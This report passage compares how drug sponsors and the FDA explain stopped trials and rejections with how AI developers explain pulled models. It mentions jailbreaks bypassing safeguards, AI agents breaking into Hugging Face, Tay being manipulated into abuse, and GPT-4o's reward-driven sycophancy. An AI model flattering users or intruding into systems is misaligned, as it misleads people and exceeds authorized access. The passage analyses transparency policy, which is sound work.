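The agency started to change this in July 2025, when it published an initial batch of letters for drugs it had since approved. In September, it promised to release new letters promptly, including those for unapproved drugs, with trade secrets removed but the company's name left in. The letters give a regulator's reasons for refusing a drug, not a sponsor's reasons for stopping a trial, but the dispute over them tests most of the arguments for confidentiality.

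In April 2026 a law firm filed a petition against the policy for an unnamed drug company. The firm counted 127 published letters for unapproved applications, at least 36 of them about applications whose existence had not been public (Dickos and Butler, 2026, *CRL Release Update*). It said the FDA had left the substance of the problems unredacted in almost half of all the letters, and that four revealed clinical details that would be highly useful to competitors.

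The FDA had said that the letters would help other companies avoid "blind alleys", and the petition took this as an admission that competitors would get shortcuts at the applicant's expense. Both are describing the learning from failure that advocates of disclosure want. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, quotes a supporter of publication who regards failures as "first and foremost, sources of knowledge". Whether companies would invest less because others can learn from their failures is an empirical question that the petition's count of letters doesn't resolve.

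The petition also argued that bad publicity from a letter in which somebody else explained a drug's problems could make a company abandon a promising drug. Critics of AI disclosure fear instead that a company will keep a dangerous product running to avoid explaining itself. Both could be true, which suggests that publicity has no single effect on how often companies stop.

There is a little evidence on candour. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, told a conference in June 2026 that she was already seeing "a lot of retrenchment" from open discussion between companies and the FDA. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*, she said companies had become more worried about what would appear in their meeting minutes. This is one lawyer's impression, and Temkin thinks that publishing the letters breaks the agency's own rules, so her account shouldn't carry much weight alone. But it can be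 checked, because if she is right, companies should now be asking the FDA fewer or vaguer written questions.

The FDA's policy of publishing drug rejection letters has been unstable. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026) reports that the agency suspended publication in April and released another batch in July. The agency also planned a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) gave October as the date for the proposal. By November, the FDA appeared to have paused publication again, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. Proposals for a regulator to publish companies' reasons therefore need to account for the possibility that the regulator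 will change its policy.

As a compromise, the petition suggested that the FDA show the company what it meant to publish before releasing a letter, hear its objections, and give it a few days to go to court. The agency already does this when a freedom of information request covers records that may be confidential. The same procedure could be used for explanations of why a trial stopped. A sponsor would immediately give the regulator a full account, and the regulator would later publish it without the trade secrets. This would be slower than a registry entry, but someone with access to the file would have read the account before the public did.

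### Keeping weaknesses from attackers

For AI, the best argument for confidentiality is security. If a developer pulls a model because a certain kind of request gets past its safeguards, anyone could use a detailed public explanation to write such requests. Other companies' models may have the same weakness, so the explanation could put their users at risk as well.

Anthropic made a commitment of this kind in June 2026. When it identifies a significant jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, it will investigate quickly and notify the appropriate parts of the US government. It will share the new safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them independently, and will take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

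This commitment is voluntary and covers jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, not pullbacks in general. A model that Anthropic dropped because it gave dangerous medical advice might fall outside it. "Significant" is also a matter of judgement, though Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

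The last of these is a good guide to when secrecy is worthwhile. Publishing a technique that only a few researchers know could do real harm, but when a technique is already circulating online, leaving it out of an official explanation mostly keeps the developer's own customers from learning about it. How often attackers learn something new from developers' explanations is an empirical question, and the answer will vary by weakness.

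Even a good security argument justifies withholding only part of an explanation. Anthropic told the public that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities, but it didn't publish the prompts. It also waited until it had a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Software companies often fix a flaw before they describe it, too. This is harder for AI developers. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a developer may never fix a weakness well enough to make the details harmless. But the developer can still say on the first day that somebody bypassed a safeguard, which helps attackers much less than revealing the method would.

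A confidential reporting duty, like a public one, needs the right trigger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company investigates a safety incident, decides whether the law requires a report, and sends any required report to the "appropriate authorities" by the deadline. OpenAI explains the incident more widely only if it considers that advisable. The framework also says that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but it does not list that decision as something to report. Cancelled releases can therefore fall outside a confidential duty, as they already do with the public incident rules.

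## The case for publishing evidence rather than stated reasons

The explanation for a stopped trial or a pulled model comes from the company itself, even when the law requires one, and outsiders usually can't check it. People who distrust these explanations want the law to require companies or regulators to release the trial's data or the regulator's own documents instead, or to give investigators access. Marty Makary, who ran the FDA until May 2026, said that sponsors must publish trial results "regardless of the data's influence on the company's share price", according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*.

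### Why readers should expect vagueness

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the model, one party knows a fact that another has to act on. The informed party can say anything without penalty, and nobody can verify it. Economists call this cheap talk. It differs from the unravelling argument, which assumes that firms can prove what they say.

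Suppose a company stops a trial after learning how harmful its drug is, on a scale from 0 to 100. Readers know only that every value is equally likely, and they want their level of worry to match the true value. The company wants them to worry 10 points less than that.

Exact honesty can't last under these conditions. If readers believed any number they were given, a company with a drug at 60 would publish 50. Readers would learn to add 10, the company would then publish 40, and soon the numbers would mean nothing.

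The company can still credibly report two broad categories, "minor" for harm below 70 and "serious" for harm above it. Readers who hear "minor" estimate the harm at 35, the middle of that range, and readers who hear "serious" estimate it at 85. If the harm is exactly 70, the company wants readers to think it is 60, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no preference between the two labels. Below 70 it does better with "minor", and above 70 with "serious", so it reports the correct category but not the exact level of harm.

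| How much less the company wants readers to worry | Most messages that readers can usefully tell apart | What each message covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Any number | The exact figure |
| 5 points | 3 | 0 to 53, 53 to 87, 87 to 100 |
| 10 points | 2 | 0 to 70, 70 to 100 |
| 25 points or more | 1 | Everything, so readers learn nothing |

The most reassuring category of stated reason is the broadest, because companies are tempted to stretch it. Registry entries roughly follow this pattern, since "business decision" covers almost anything, while "liver injuries" is fairly precise.

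The model counts against fixed categories. If interests differ by 10 points, readers learn no more from a form with seven boxes than from one with two, because companies will tick whichever box suits them and readers will discount it accordingly. The model also gives companies a reason to accept a rule requiring them to publish evidence. Before the results are in, a company would do better on average if it could commit to publishing them, because vague categories make readers worry too much about some drugs and too little about others.

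But in the model, lying has no consequences. In practice, a sponsor that lies on a legal form risks a penalty, and one that misleads investors may need their money again next year. Both facts should make sponsors more careful, as long as somebody can find out that they lied.

### Results by a deadline

The law already requires sponsors of many American trials to publish evidence. They must generally post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, even if the trial stopped early, though they can get more time for a product the FDA hasn't yet approved. The results include how many people entered and left each group, how they did on the main outcomes, and how many had serious side effects. A reader might find, for instance, that a trial whose stated reason for stopping was "business decision" had four liver injuries in the treated group and none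 in the other.

In March 2026 the FDA wrote to about 2,200 sponsors about missing trial results. BioSpace reports that the agency described the letters as an extra chance to comply before it considered regulatory action.

Most of the work falls to the sponsor, which has to clean and tabulate data from a project it has abandoned, perhaps after the people who ran it have left. This is a much heavier burden for a university or a small firm than for a large drug company. A company that stopped its trial because it ran out of money may have nobody left to do the work.

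Results also can't show why anyone made the decision, and a withdrawn trial has no results to post. The CONVINCE data published in *JAMA* showed that Covera had done about as well as the standard drugs, but readers had only Henry Black's word on whether the sponsor had known this when it closed the trial.

### The regulator's own letters

The FDA's complete response letters explain why it won't approve a drug as submitted, and often describe what the company could do to address the problems. Publishing them gives readers a second account alongside the company's, from an agency that has no share price to protect, though it may want to defend its decision.

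BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* describes a company that, when FDA rejection letters were still private, kept insisting it needed more clarity about why the agency had rejected its drug. The letter and the minutes of its meetings with the FDA showed that the agency's position had been clear and consistent. The company never told investors the reasons for the rejection. FDA researchers found in 2015 that such omissions were common.

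By late 2026, the FDA had published hundreds of its drug rejection letters, though at an uneven pace. It released more than 200 in July 2025 and another 89 that September. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, found 458 in the agency's database on 13 August 2026. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) noted that the FDA had published nothing about its refusal of a gout treatment from Sobi in late June, during a pause that began in April. When the agency resumed publication on 10 July, the new batch included a refusal that the Chinese company Hengrui announced the same day, as Fierce Biotech reported.

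If the FDA paused again in November, as Liu reported on the 12th, the pause was short. The agency rejected a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics on 13 November and a cell therapy from Capricor Therapeutics about a week later, and both rejection letters were on its website by 2 December, according to Hobbs (2026) in *Watchdog Wednesday*. Summit had announced that the FDA wanted proof that patients lived longer, and had added that no approved treatment for the same patients has shown this. Investors could now compare Summit's account with the letter.

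The policy still lacks a secure legal basis. For years the FDA said it would have to change its regulations before it could publish letters about unapproved drugs, because a letter reveals that an application exists. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, points out that the agency then began publishing them without changing the regulations (CSPI, 2026). The FDA's planned rule is meant to provide the legal basis, and Makary also asked Congress for explicit authority before he left.

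Publishing the letters takes FDA staff time, since someone has to remove the trade secrets from each one. In *An Incomplete Response*, a column in Life Science Leader, Josh Morrison, who heads the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, recalls that former commissioner Scott Gottlieb favoured publication but decided against it. Gottlieb later said that the obstacle was the work of redaction, not the industry's objections. Morrison thinks the problem remains unsolved, and that the policy may fail if the FDA can't redact quickly and consistently.

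Publishing the FDA's refusal letters exposes companies to legal risk. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warns that shareholders who sue may cite any discrepancy between a company's statements and the letter. Much of the benefit of publication comes from this risk, because it gives companies a reason to describe the refusal accurately.

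A letter still gives only one side's account. When the FDA published an earlier refusal of Capricor's cell therapy, the company complained that nobody had warned it and that the agency had misinterpreted its data. The letters also cover only drugs submitted for approval. A company that stops a trial halfway usually has not applied for approval, so most terminated trials will never have a letter.

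### Clinical holds stay private

Clinical holds, the FDA's orders to stop or delay a trial, are much closer to this report's subject than complete response letters, but the FDA's publication of those letters doesn't extend to holds. *Complete Response Letters*, the database's introductory page, covers only decisions on applications to market drugs and biological products. For drugs not yet on the market, the rules that keep trial applications confidential generally cover holds too.

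The FDA has twice considered changing this. In 2010 it proposed disclosing when it had put a trial application on hold, or when one had been terminated or withdrawn, MedCity News reported. An older proposal covered trials of gene therapy and of transplants from animals to people. The FDA would have published changes in a trial's status with the date and the reason, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). This would have been close to an official version of the "Why Study Stopped" field, but the FDA withdrew the proposal.

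The agency's latest plans don't fill the gap either. *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026), published on 2 October, promises to "maximize disclosure" and includes patients deciding whether to join a trial among the people who need information. Those patients would probably learn more from a hold than from a rejection letter. *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026) lists five areas in the plan: rejection letters, the progress of applications, alternatives to older testing methods, labelling, and inspection records. Holds might conceivably fit under the progress of applications, but the list doesn't name them.

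CSPI's *Table 2. Changes necessary to implement report recommendations* (2026) lists disclosing clinical holds as a recommendation that the FDA has yet to carry out. According to the table, the agency would have to change its regulations, and Congress might have to change the law. The FDA used to say something similar about publishing rejection letters, so the legal barrier may be weaker than it looks. But publishing holds without a new rule would invite the same legal challenge that interrupted publication of the letters.

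### Investigators after an AI incident

For most AI models, no regulator has a file like the FDA's file on a drug, so outsiders have to get evidence from the developer. After an incident, the developer gives investigators its logs of what the model did, any reasoning the model wrote down, relevant internal messages, and access to its staff. The investigators reconstruct the events and compare them with the developer's account. They then publish a report, usually after the developer has checked it for secrets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated this way after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026.

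Good access can reveal things that no stated reason would, such as when staff first noticed a problem and what they chose not to test. Investigators can also sometimes rerun the same model on the same task many times to see how often it misbehaves, whereas they can't rerun a clinical trial on the same patients.

Publishing evidence takes the developer's staff time and risks leaking its methods. It may also compromise users' privacy if the logs contain their conversations. Somebody also has to pay the investigators, probably the company under investigation, which would make them less independent.

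What outside investigators can learn depends heavily on their terms of access. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can demand records and question witnesses without the airline's consent. A group invited in by a developer has no such power, and it may hope to be invited back. Even with full access, investigators can't recover information that nobody recorded. They also need a known incident to investigate, so a quietly cancelled launch would go unexamined.

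### Small trials and selected evidence

Defenders of stated reasons reply that evidence from a stopped trial often shows very little. The median trial that Williams and colleagues found had 21 participants. Even if all 21 took the drug and none had a particular injury, the drug could still cause that injury in up to 13% of patients, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the five people in Veru's enobosarm trial, the figure would be 45%. Results like these can't show that a drug is safe, and a nervous reader may mistake chance for a pattern.

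This is right about most single trials, but less so about many trials together. If ten trials of similar drugs had 21 people each and nobody was injured, the ceiling on the injury rate would fall to about 1.4%. A rare and dramatic harm, such as one unexplained case of liver failure in a healthy volunteer, matters however small the trial.

Their other reply, that outsiders see only what a company shows them, is harder to answer. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing each safety test. If its developer runs ten independent tests, the model has about a 95% chance of passing at least three, and the developer can publish only those three. If the developer had to name three tests beforehand and publish every result, the model would have a 12.5% chance of passing all three, but the published evidence of three passes would look the same.

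Clinical trials have some protection against selective reporting because the sponsor registers its main outcomes before the results are in. AI developers have no comparable register of planned tests, so a duty to publish test results would achieve little unless it also specified which tests' results to publish or required all of them.

### How evidence makes reasons worth reading

Evidence and required reasons compete for some resources, such as a regulator's staff and a legislature's patience, but otherwise they mostly complement each other. Data can show what happened to the patients but not what the board was thinking. The board can explain its thinking in a stated reason, but that alone gives readers no grounds to believe it.

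A company has more reason to answer honestly if the evidence will be published. Suppose it gains $20 million by falsely denying that findings contributed to its decision, and would pay $100 million if caught. On average, it profits from lying if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. Without data or documents, that chance may be so close to zero that no realistic fine would deter the lie. Publishing the results raises the chance of getting caught, especially in large trials, where the tables would clearly show harm.

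Whether evidence or a stated reason is more useful depends on the case. If a trial had only five participants, readers will probably learn more from an honest sentence about why it stopped than from a table of results. If a developer cancels an AI model before anyone uses it, a required reason may be the only information outsiders ever get. Reasons also come sooner. A sponsor normally has to update a trial's status within 30 days, while the results may take a year or more, and in the meantime other patients are deciding whether to join trials of similar drugs.

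The sponsor should say immediately whether findings contributed to the stop, and post the data later so that others can check that statement. ClinicalTrials.gov already lists a trial's reason for stopping and its results in the same record, so the two are easy to compare.

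## How often stopped trials give vague business reasons or none

Cases such as CONVINCE and Veru's enobosarm trial can suggest that most stopped trials go unexplained, which anyone can check by downloading and counting the "Why Study Stopped" entries. Research teams that have done so report that 8% to 58% of stopped trials lack a clear reason. Most of that spread comes from differences in how the teams counted.

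### Terminated trials with posted results

Williams and colleagues started with the 7,646 clinical trials that had results on ClinicalTrials.gov on 19 February 2013. They kept the 905 that sponsors had labelled terminated and that had enrolled at least one person. Two of the researchers independently categorized each trial's reason for stopping, then settled their disagreements. Their initial agreement was close, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

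| Stated reason | Trials | Share of the 905 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow enrolment | 350 | 38.7% |
| Data from the trial itself | 193 | 21.3% |
| No reason given | 93 | 10.3% |
| Unspecified business or strategic decision | 77 | 8.5% |
| Problems in running the trial | 58 | 6.4% |
| Outside information, such as another trial's results | 51 | 5.6% |
| Funding | 34 | 3.8% |
| Product withdrawn | 18 | 2.0% |
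| Shortage of the drug | 17 | 1.9% |
| Other, including uninformative text | 14 | 1.5% |

Blank entries, unspecified business decisions and the leftover category add up to 184 trials, or about one in five. People sometimes quote higher figures from the same study because Williams and colleagues gave the smaller categories as percentages of the 619 trials that stopped for stated reasons other than their own data. Of those 619 trials, 12.4% stopped because of business decisions and 57% because of slow enrolment.

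The 21% for data-driven stops is, if anything, too high, because when an entry gave several reasons, the researchers put trial data first. They had hoped to separate safety from efficacy, but sponsors often combined the two. One entry cited "the perceived risk-benefit ratio for individuals with early active RA" (rheumatoid arthritis), which could mean that the drug was too harmful, not effective enough, or both.

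Williams and colleagues also checked whether readers could find figures for each trial's main outcome, in the registry or in a journal article published by December 2013. A sponsor could post results without such figures if it explained why it had none.

| Reason for stopping | Main outcome in the registry | Main outcome in a journal |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the trial (193 trials) | 91% | 46% |
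| Other stated reasons (619) | 65% | 14% |
| No reason given (93) | 76% | 26% |
| All (905) | 72% | 22% |

The trials with no reason fall between the other two groups on both measures, so they may be a mixture of the two. If unexplained stops of each kind reported results as often as explained stops of the same kind, then about 44% of the unexplained trials would be data-driven stops according to the registry figures, and 38% according to the journal figures, compared with 24% of trials that gave a reason. This is weak evidence, since with only 93 trials the true share could be anything from about a tenth to well over half. The pattern may also just reflect larger unexplained trials, since trials that got closer to their enrolment target reported results more often. Still, it gives readers some reason to be more suspicious of a blank entry than of an average one.

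The study's main limitation is that all 905 trials had posted results, which many stopped trials lack. *Reasons for Premature Conclusion of Late Phase Clinical Trials* (Guinn, Wilhelm and Shoulson, 2020) examined 320 phase 3 trials that ended early after recruitment had begun, and 78% had no results in the registry at the time. Sponsors that post results are probably more diligent about the rest of the record, so trials without posted results might omit the reason for stopping more often. However, *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026) did not require posted results, and it too found no reason for 10% of 367 terminated trials at university hospitals.

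### When "unknown" shares a category with "other"

Cancer trials appear to give vague reasons or none much more often. *Early Termination of Oncology Clinical Trials in the United States* (Zhang and DuBois, 2022) examined 8,687 cancer trials registered between September 2007 and June 2015 with at least one American site. Of these, 1,975 were terminated. The most common category of reason was "Other, Multiple Reasons, or Unknown" (36.9%), followed by slow enrolment (34.5%).

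The 36.9% figure includes sponsors that gave a reason as well as those that gave none. Zhang and DuBois had separate categories only for enrolment, funding, efficacy, lack of efficacy and side effects, so they grouped sponsors that reported a drug shortage or a "business decision" with those that wrote nothing.

Excluding trials stopped because of trial data, slow enrolment or funding from the 905 in the earlier study, as was done for the cancer trials, leaves 328, or 36.2%. That is almost exactly the cancer figure, yet only 93 of the 328 had no stated reason. Cancer sponsors may be no more secretive than others, but the published categories aren't enough to tell.

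### Trials that never enrolled anyone

*Exploring the publication gap in pediatric randomized clinical trials* (Nebeska, Souckova and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,088 randomized drug trials that were open to children and registered between 2011 and 2013. By the end of 2017, 180 of them had stopped without completing, a count that includes withdrawn trials as well as terminated ones. The reason was missing or unclear for 22.8% of the 180, even after the team had searched published articles for it. The stated reason was a company or business decision for another 12.2% and enrolment for 32.2%.

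Sponsors withdrew 69 of the 180 trials and gave no clear reason for 25 of them (36%). The other 111 were terminated or suspended, and 16 of those had no clear reason (14%). A missing reason matters less for a withdrawn trial, because it had no participants and no findings to conceal, though bad news from another trial of the same drug could have led the sponsor to withdraw it. But one of the 16 terminated or suspended trials with no clear reason had enrolled more than 1,000 people, more than any other uncompleted trial in the study.

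Rees, Pica and colleagues (2019), in *Noncompletion and nonpublication of trials studying rare diseases*, studied 659 randomized trials, of which 199 had been terminated, suspended or withdrawn. Where the registry entry was missing or unclear, they asked the investigators and sponsors. Even after these inquiries, 11.1% of the 199 had no reason given, and 16.0% had a company or business reason.

Trials with no stated reason had enrolled only 139 of the 6,349 participants in discontinued trials, or about 2%. Trials with a business reason accounted for 17%. More than half of the participants had been in trials that stopped for what the team called informative reasons, such as a safety concern or an early sign that the treatment did or didn't work. For rare diseases, at least, the typical unexplained stop affected few people or none. The obligation to participants that Psaty and Rennie wrote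 about is therefore a better argument against vague business reasons than against missing reasons.

### Records that nobody updates

The highest figures come from studies that count abandoned records as stopped trials. ClinicalTrials.gov lists a trial's status as "unknown" if its completion date has passed and nobody has verified its status in the past two years. Such a trial may have stopped, or finished normally without anyone updating the record. Because the sponsor has not declared a stop, it has never had to give a reason.

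*Discontinuation and nonpublication analysis of chronic pain randomized controlled trials* (Jacobsen, Moore and colleagues, 2023) found that 112 of 408 late-stage trials were discontinued, and 53 of those 112 (47.3%) had no reason in the registry. The paper counted "unknown" trials as discontinued, along with terminated, withdrawn and suspended ones.

The team then tried to get the missing reasons by email. It found addresses for 27 of the 53 trials that lacked one, wrote to each up to three times, and received ten replies. The effort recovered reasons for fewer than a quarter of the 53 trials and raised the total with a known reason from 59 to 71 of 112, which left 37% unexplained. If a sponsor doesn't record its reason when it stops a trial, outsiders probably won't be able to get it later.

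Even the reasons that Jacobsen and colleagues obtained are hard to interpret. They put 41 of the 71 under "administrative recommendations", a category that included changes in company strategy, good results from other studies, and advice from a data monitoring committee, the experts who review a trial's results while it is running. A committee's advice may be the most informative reason, but the category does not distinguish it from the least informative.

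Abandoned records can greatly inflate the count of trials stopped without a stated reason. *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials* (Butler, Mehra and colleagues, 2024) found no reason in the registry for 33 of 57 discontinued trials of treatments for brain and nervous system tumours, or 58%. But 29 of the 57 merely had the status "unknown". If all 29 were among the 33 without a reason, which seems likely, sponsors failed to explain only four of the 28 trials they had declared terminated or withdrawn, or 14%. The chronic-pain figure is probably too high for the same reason, but the published numbers don't allow the same correction.

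Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a failed trial. Jovanovic, Gavric and colleagues (2026), in *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure*, found ten definitions in 66 studies that used ClinicalTrials.gov. They recommend counting terminated and withdrawn trials as failures and excluding those listed as "unknown". National registries also use terms differently. According to *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials*, a "terminated" trial in China's drug-trial registry is one that the sponsor has halted but may restart.

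A trial record that the sponsor has stopped updating is arguably worse than one that gives no reason for stopping, because readers can't tell whether the trial stopped. Requiring sponsors to give reasons wouldn't fix this unless they also had to update the trial's status.

### Companies and everyone else

Most of these studies combine companies with universities and hospitals, which hides a large difference between the two groups. *The global landscape of pediatric monoclonal antibody (mAb) clinical trials* (Sharma, Mukherjee and Lynch, 2026) covers trials of antibody drugs that were open to children. It counts 197 stated or missing reasons across 195 terminated trials. Overall, 14.7% were unknown or unclear and 9.6% were business decisions, but these percentages differ by funder.

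| Funder | Reasons counted | Business decision | Unknown or unclear | Slow enrolment or dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 65 | 29% | 11% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 132 | 0% | 17% | 47% |

Companies left the reason blank or unclear less often than other funders did. But when business decisions are counted too, companies gave no information about the drug or the trial in 40% of cases, compared with 17% for other funders. An average across all sponsors therefore understates how vague companies are, and a legal duty would mainly target companies.

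Multiple sclerosis trials fit this pattern. *Determinants of clinical trial failure in multiple sclerosis* (Rivero-de-Aguilar, Pérez-Ríos and colleagues, 2025) covers 282 late-stage drug trials, 81% of which industry sponsored or collaborated on, and classes 71 as failed. The reason given was an unspecified business decision for 26.8% of the failed trials. For another 28.2%, the researchers found no reason even after searching the literature and emailing the investigators up to three times.

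That failed group excludes trials that stopped for safety, efficacy or other reasons the team considered legitimate, which makes vague reasons look more common. But there were just eight such trials, and including them lowers the two figures to 24% and 25%. The heavy involvement of industry and the team's decision to count "unknown" trials as failures probably explain more of the difference. Rivero-de-Aguilar and colleagues also warn that "business decision" may be a euphemism for poor interim results, but we can't tell how often it is by counting entries.

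*Drug development in psoriatic arthritis* used Trialtrove, a commercial database, and attributed 42.2% of about 45 terminations to business decisions. Another third were trials that never started, which the public registry would normally list as withdrawn. Because there were so few trials and the reasons didn't come from the public registry, this figure can't show that psoriatic arthritis is an unusually secretive field.

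### Entries that name no cause

Counting only blank entries misses those that contain text but no reason. Yerunkar and colleagues could not classify ten of their 367 trials, including one whose entry read "Core study 12011.201 was terminated" and another that read "Protocol modification". Sharma and colleagues found four terminated trials whose stated reason was "Study Complete" and excluded them from the analysis.

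*Global landscape of yttrium-90 clinical trials* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the reasons given for discontinuing 93 trials of a radioactive cancer treatment. Fifteen (16%) had no stated reason. Another 12 had entries that only restated the stop, reported that the sponsor had withdrawn, or cited unspecified business or feasibility problems. Examples include "Research Cancelled" and "Participants are no longer being examined or treated", which is part of the registry's definition of a terminated trial. In total, 27 trials (29%) had a vague reason or none.

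Drawing that line takes judgement, and coders sometimes disagree. Yerunkar and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.83, close to that of the 2015 study. But *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), the genetic study that EMBL described, reported kappas of only 0.66 to 0.80 for three pairs of annotators.

### Do most terminations go unexplained?

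The table sets the main counts side by side.

| Study | Stopped trials counted | No clear reason | Business reason | Slow enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 905 terminated, all with posted results | 10% | 8.5% | 39% |
| Zhang and DuBois | 1,975 terminated, cancer | Part of a pooled 37% | Part of the same 37% | 34.5% |
| Nebeska and colleagues | 180 terminated, withdrawn or suspended, children | 23% | 12% | 32% |
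| Rees and colleagues | 199 terminated, withdrawn or suspended, rare diseases | 11% after asking sponsors | 16% | 31% |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | 112 including "unknown", chronic pain | 47%, or 37% after emails | Pooled with other reasons | 21% |
| Rivero-de-Aguilar and colleagues | 71 including "unknown", multiple sclerosis | 28% after emails | 27% | 28% |
| Sharma and colleagues | 195 terminated, antibody drugs | 15% | 10% | 38% |

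Among trials that had enrolled people and that the sponsor openly declared stopped, the share with no clear reason is fairly steady. It was 10% in the 2015 study, 14% in the paediatric study when withdrawn trials are excluded, and 15% for the antibody drugs. *regCOVID*, a project that tracked COVID-19 studies, found no explanatory reason for 22 of 174 terminated trials (13%). *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials*, a review of 2,202 discontinued trials, found no clear reason for 8%.

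Sponsors give an intelligible reason for roughly 85% to 90% of terminated trials, if a general business reason counts. By that measure, the claim that most terminations go unexplained is false. It is closer to the truth if "unexplained" means that readers can't tell whether findings about the drug played a part, which was the case for about three-quarters of the entries that Pak and colleagues examined.

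This is compatible with the view of Williams and colleagues that the entries were usually good enough to classify. An entry that reads "slow enrolment" is easy to classify, but readers can't tell from it whether anyone had also looked at the results and been disappointed.

### Slow enrolment as an explanation

Slow enrolment is the most common specific reason in nearly all of these studies, and it accounts for 36.7% of the 28,561 stopped trials that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues classified by computer. It seems a much better answer than "business decision", because it is a definite problem that outsiders can partly check against the enrolment figures, but it doesn't explain why enrolment was slow.

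Rivero-de-Aguilar and colleagues list several possible causes. The disease may be rare, the entry criteria too narrow, or the visits and tests too much trouble for patients and staff. Another trial may be competing for the same people, or a better standard treatment may have appeared. Patients may also distrust the experimental drug. Most of these causes suggest poor planning at worst, but distrust could be a response to side effects that doctors had already noticed.

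Slow enrolment can be a sign of a drug's success. Among the terminated cancer trials, Zhang and DuBois found that enrolment problems were most common in phase 4, at 47.8%. Phase 4 trials often study drugs already on the market, and Zhang and DuBois note that patients may be able to get the treatment without joining. A sponsor could therefore truthfully enter "slow enrolment" whether its drug is readily available or worries doctors.

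Enrolment also depends partly on the sponsor's choices. A company that still believes in its drug can open more sites or spend more on recruitment, while one that has lost interest can let a slow trial fail. Zhang and DuBois found that enrolment was the stated reason for ending only 15.7% of terminated industry-funded cancer trials, against 46.7% of those in the category that included universities and foundations. Companies may be better at recruiting, or quicker to stop for other reasons. But when a well-funded company blames enrolment, readers may reasonably wonder why it did not try harder, and the registry field has room for an explanation in its 250 characters.

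## What AI developers have said when pulling models or pausing work

There is no registry of AI pullbacks, so researchers can't count them the way they count terminated trials. Readers can still compare individual cases on five points: who decided, what reason the company gave, how long outsiders waited for it, what data came with it, and whether anyone independent checked it.

### Tay, Galactica and Gemini's pictures of people

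Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users, on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, apologized in a blog post that week. He wrote that some users had coordinated an attack on a weakness Microsoft had overlooked in testing, but he didn't say what the weakness was.

Meta explained even less in November 2022, when it closed the public demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, after three days. The model produced fluent text about science that was often false. The team thanked people for their feedback and announced that it had paused the demo, but did not mention any fault in the model.

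Google gave specific reasons when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people in February 2024. Gemini had been producing historically inaccurate pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War. A day after the pause, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Once Google restored the feature, users could test this explanation by requesting the same pictures again.

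Users had already published the faults in all three cases, so the companies had only the cause left to disclose. Meta did not explain what caused Galactica's faults, but it therefore withheld less than a drug sponsor does when it cites a "business decision" for ending a trial.

### Two explanations of the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI explained its GPT-4o rollback twice in one week, so readers can see what a fuller account adds. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and its own monitoring had convinced it that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

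The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days. OpenAI wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Much of the rest was about its plans, such as letting users choose between several personalities. Critics had reason to call this thin, because users already knew that the model flattered them, and OpenAI did not say what its tests had found before the launch or whether anyone had doubts.

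In its longer post of 2 May, OpenAI described how it trains a model by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked useful separately, including a new reward signal based on users' ratings and better use of the chatbot's memory and of recent data. OpenAI's early view was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

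Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer wins. If users' ratings make up 40% of the score, the totals are

honest: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

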